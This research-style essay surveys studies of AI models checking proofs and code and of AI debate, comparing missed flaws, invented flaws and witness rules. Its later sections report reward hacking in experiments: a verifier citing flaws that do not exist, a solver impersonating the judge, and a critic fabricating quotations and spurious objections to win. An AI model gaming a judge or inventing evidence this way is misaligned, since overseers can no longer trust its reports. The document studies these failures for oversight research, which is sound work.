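The same commenter raised a problem that affects easier questions too. If every honest refutation could be answered with a convincing false one, the first debater could open with a lie, and the second would concede to avoid losing 2 points. The essay's author agreed that this was serious and later acknowledged that the case for the new scoring rule needs odd assumptions, under which debate looks unpromising in general. The rule still has a practical advantage for training. In a zero-sum debate about a yes-or-no question, one side always has to argue for something false, so developers can't penalise lying without disrupting the game. If a debater may concede, both can be honest. Developers could then penalise deliberate deception in either debater, if they had a reliable way to detect it inside a model.

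## Evidence from people and models hunting for flaws

"This proof contains an error" is an existential claim, and the faulty step is its witness. "This proof is correct" is universal, because it covers every step. AI models now check many proofs, programs and papers, so researchers can compare how the two claims fare in practice. Three rates describe a checker:

- **Real flaws found:** the share of flawed work that it rejects.
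- **Flawed work passed as clean:** the share of flawed work that it accepts. This and the first rate add up to 100%.
- **False alarms:** the share of sound work that it rejects.

A checker that had to show a careful judge every flaw it claimed would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would pass some flawed work because it can't search everywhere. Real models pass flawed work and also raise false alarms.

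*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two early studies, by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024). Model critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in model-written code, but the critics also made up problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics and gave answers that were harder to criticise. Models have since become strong enough to check research mathematics, but they still make up problems.

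### Missed flaws and invented flaws

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), researchers asked models to check 247 correct logical proofs and 53 buggy ones. DeepSeek-V3 called all 247 correct proofs wrong. DeepSeek-Reasoner passed the most buggy proofs, 28 of the 53, while Llama 405b and o4-mini each passed about 40% of them. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, still rejected 12% of the correct proofs. False alarms outnumbered missed bugs for every model, partly because the test had almost five times as many correct proofs as buggy ones.

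Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on AI-written proofs, graded by human experts, of Olympiad-level problems. They scored each model by averaging the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap came from missed flaws, because the small models accepted on average 13.3 percentage points more of the flawed proofs than the frontier models did, while the shares of correct proofs the two groups rejected differed by only 1.1 points.

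This partly fits the theory, because a missed flaw is a failed search and a stronger model searches better. False alarms seem to have a different cause, since a stronger model raised about as many as a weaker one.

The small models missed flaws either by repeating the faulty reasoning and approving it, or by supplying a missing argument themselves without mentioning the gap. Naik and colleagues turned the second failure into a test by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was substantial.

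Changing the prompt to demand strict step-by-step grading brought missed flaws close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's score fell by 27.3%. A low miss rate doesn't show that a checker is good unless its false-alarm rate is also low, because a checker that rejects everything never misses a flaw.

Varying the prompts helped more than making them stricter. GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 known errors with a set of 12 different prompts, but only 108 with the strictest single prompt. The 12 prompts also raised false alarms on up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so Naik and colleagues built a second set and accepted a proof if at least 8 of 12 checks approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2% and reduced both missed errors and false alarms.

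### Making the critic show the flaw

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tried a rule close to debate with a witness. The checker may call a proof step flawed only if it gives an "explicit flaw witness", such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold. It must then check the alleged flaw again. It may call a step verified only after writing out the reasoning and supporting every outside result. Every other step stays open.

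Sun compared this checker with three simpler ones on 21 research-level proofs, 11 correct and 10 flawed. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Checker | Flaws found (of 10) | Flawed proofs passed (of 10) | False alarms (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 7.67 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 8 | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 1 | 2 |
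| Codex 5.4, with the witness rule | 10 | 0 | 3 |

Contrary to what one would expect, the witness rule did not reduce false alarms. This is partly because Sun's checker rejects a proof by default if five attempts in a row bring no progress on the open steps, so a correct proof can fail without anyone showing a flaw in it.

A witness can also be accurate and still not matter. In one proof, the checker pointed out that a matrix of the stated type may have zeros on its diagonal, which would make a later division impossible. Experts in the field take for granted that these matrices have no such zeros. The checker had found a real counterexample to the text as written, but not to what the mathematicians meant. A judge who didn't know the convention would probably have accepted the counterexample.

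The sample is small, so a difference of one or two proofs is weak evidence. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when simply asked to find flaws, but suspects that the model had seen the answers online.

Training can penalise invented flaws directly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to match the scores that experts had given to proofs (1, 0.5 or 0). They noticed that it could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and citing a flaw that wasn't there. So they trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to rate whether the cited flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores became no more accurate. Counting only right and wrong verdicts would miss both this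 improvement and any invented flaws in proofs that really are flawed.

Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like", since one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Shao and colleagues later used the same two models to label new proofs without people. A proof gets a low score only if several analyses report a problem and a majority of meta-checks confirm each one. It gets a perfect score if none of many analyses produces a problem that survives the meta-checks, so a perfect score rests on a failed search for flaws.

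For code, a program can serve as the meta-verifier. Suppose a maintainer receives AI-written bug reports on a set of files, and one in twenty of the files has a bug. If the AI had GPT-5.4's rates from Sun's test, it would report 77% of the buggy files and 24% of the sound ones, so only about 14% of its reports would be real. The maintainer can ask each reporter for an input that triggers the bug and run the code on it. This filters out invented bugs in seconds, but it also filters out real bugs that the reporter can't reproduce.

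The maintainer can't make the same demand of someone who reports that the code is secure, because no single run demonstrates it.

### How much a clean review proves

In Sun's test, GPT-5.4 accepted 10.67 proofs on average, of which 8.33, or 78%, were correct. That figure depends on the share of correct proofs in the test, which was about half. If only one proof in ten were correct, as may happen with attempts at hard problems, a checker with the same error rates would accept about 76 correct proofs and 210 incorrect ones out of every 1,000. Only about 27% of the proofs it accepted would then be correct.

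Repeating the check helps less than it would if reviews erred independently, in which case a proof that passed three reviews would be correct about 79% of the time. All three of Sun's simpler checkers passed the same flawed proof in repeated runs, because it presented a false piece of specialist knowledge within a rigorous-looking argument. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, warns: "A verifier that fails to break a claim does not certify it". The verifier would miss any error it shared with the writer.

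*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives recent cases with much stronger models. In one, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 checked an early draft of a number theory paper on the Manin constant conjecture in twelve separate rounds and found no errors. OSVerify, a checking system that runs on top of a language model, then found an error that affected three places. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, so the difference probably came from how it searched. In another case, GPT-6 Pro tried to repair a faulty proof. Three AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repair, but OSVerify found an error that broke it.

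OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. These case studies show that a dozen clean reviews can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

DeepSeekMath-V2 gives the most encouraging evidence that finding no flaw after a long search is informative. For hard problems, its developers kept refining proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or the budget ran out. Human experts judged that the system fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in three competitions, and the proofs of those 20 had passed all 64 checks. On the problems it did not solve, it typically identified the real faults in its own work. These results show that good proofs pass, but the report doesn't include a count of bad proofs that also passed all 64 checks, which a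 reader would need to judge how much a clean review means.

A clean review is also better evidence against some types of error than others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers inserted errors into scientific papers and counted how many each AI reviewer found. GPT-5.5 with structured instructions found 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. It found 76% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning, but only 18% and 58% of the citation errors. A clean report from this reviewer is therefore stronger evidence that a paper's equations are correct than that its references are.

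Later work sometimes tests a verdict that nothing is wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 published theorems into formal statements and reviewed them, and then ran three rounds of AI audits. The audits found mistakes in 11 translations that human reviewers had passed. In 7 more cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The audits found nothing wrong with the other 32. By October 2026, AI provers had proved 40 of the 50 statements, and nobody had found another mistake. The proofs show that those 40 statements are true, but not that they match the papers.

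### Critics rewarded for winning

The checkers so far had no stake in the verdict, but Elasky and colleagues studied critics in a debate. A strong model proposes an answer, a second copy of that model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer alone.

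In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. Critics gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program fails. When the critics erred, they mostly endorsed a wrong answer rather than inventing an objection. The theory predicts this pattern, and these critics were free to agree, so they had little reason to make up a flaw.

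The other two pairings showed no gain. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked less. In the reviewed cases, the judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time when it saw only the proposer's argument. With a critic, it did so 16% to 31% of the time and mostly summarised the two sides' arguments.

An update in June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), suggests that the problem is wider. In one of the successful pairings, the judge's recall (the share of the relevant answers that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because questions that mislead the critic are harder. But Elasky and colleagues think that judges are probably accepting much of what critics tell them without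 checking it.

Rewarding a critic for winning makes the problem worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a weaker model decides whether Alice's final answer is right. Bob gains whatever Alice loses, so he always has an incentive to claim there is an error.

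Debate improved Alice's accuracy, as its designers had hoped. When she trained against the judge without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her answers contained passages impersonating the judge or Bob, and her accuracy fell while her reward rose. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. It peaked at 72.6% without him and at 77.3% when training used the true answers.

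Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In preliminary runs without a length limit on his critiques, he won on almost all problems, so correct solutions lost too. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words. When the judge couldn't reason at length, he made up quotations from Alice's solution.

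A made-up quotation is about the easiest false witness to expose, since the judge has Alice's text and could simply search it. The theory assumes that the judge checks what the debater shows, but this judge often didn't, and in those cases Bob could claim that a flaw existed without finding one. Letting Alice reply to Bob helped the weakened judge and raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level she reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

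The rules also required the judge to do more than check a witness. It had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and finding a flaw in her reasoning wasn't enough, because flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that the judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which loses some of debate's theoretical advantage.

In their own summary, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and may lie. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer, so false alarms do no harm if she still learns to solve problems. That is reasonable for training, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether a particular objection is true.

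Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which training on easier mathematics problems made the solver more accurate, while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by sampling 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques per solution, then favouring those that won. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but favouring the most persuasive critiques brought no clear further gain.

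False alarms also hurt honest critics. The critics in that experiment had to write without reasoning first, so they often listed several "flaws" and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge was suspicious and tended to disbelieve the real flaw too.

### What known answers leave untested

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could count mistakes. Often the judge could have managed without help, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, where it solved about 66% of the problems alone. The best evidence that a critic can help a judge with problems it can't solve alone comes from Elasky and colleagues' logic puzzles, of which Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% without help. With a stronger critic, its score for labelling answers as right or wrong rose from 0.77 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, checking a proposed answer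 to a puzzle is far easier than finding one, which may not be true of other questions.

None of the experiments tested obfuscated arguments, and Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about them doesn't directly apply to their form of debate. The human debates of 2020 are still the main evidence that such arguments defeat honest opponents in practice.

Planted errors have a similar limit. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors inserted into papers and warns that they may not resemble the errors in real papers. The benchmark measures how many planted errors a reviewer finds but not how many false objections it raises, because experts would have to check every objection by hand.

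*OpenProblemBench* (2026) had four AI reviewers judge GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the same 82 open problems in the theoretical sciences, for which there is no answer key. A GPT model judged 15 of them solved, Kimi 13, and GLM and Qwen 9 each. The GPT reviewer and GLM must therefore disagree about at least six attempts, and on each of those one of them has either passed flawed work or rejected sound work. But the GPT reviewer was the strictest on the attempts by Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, accepting between 1 and 3 from each where the other reviewers accepted between 5 and 7. These counts could mean that it favours a model from its own company, or that it is the best of the four at telling good proofs from bad ones.
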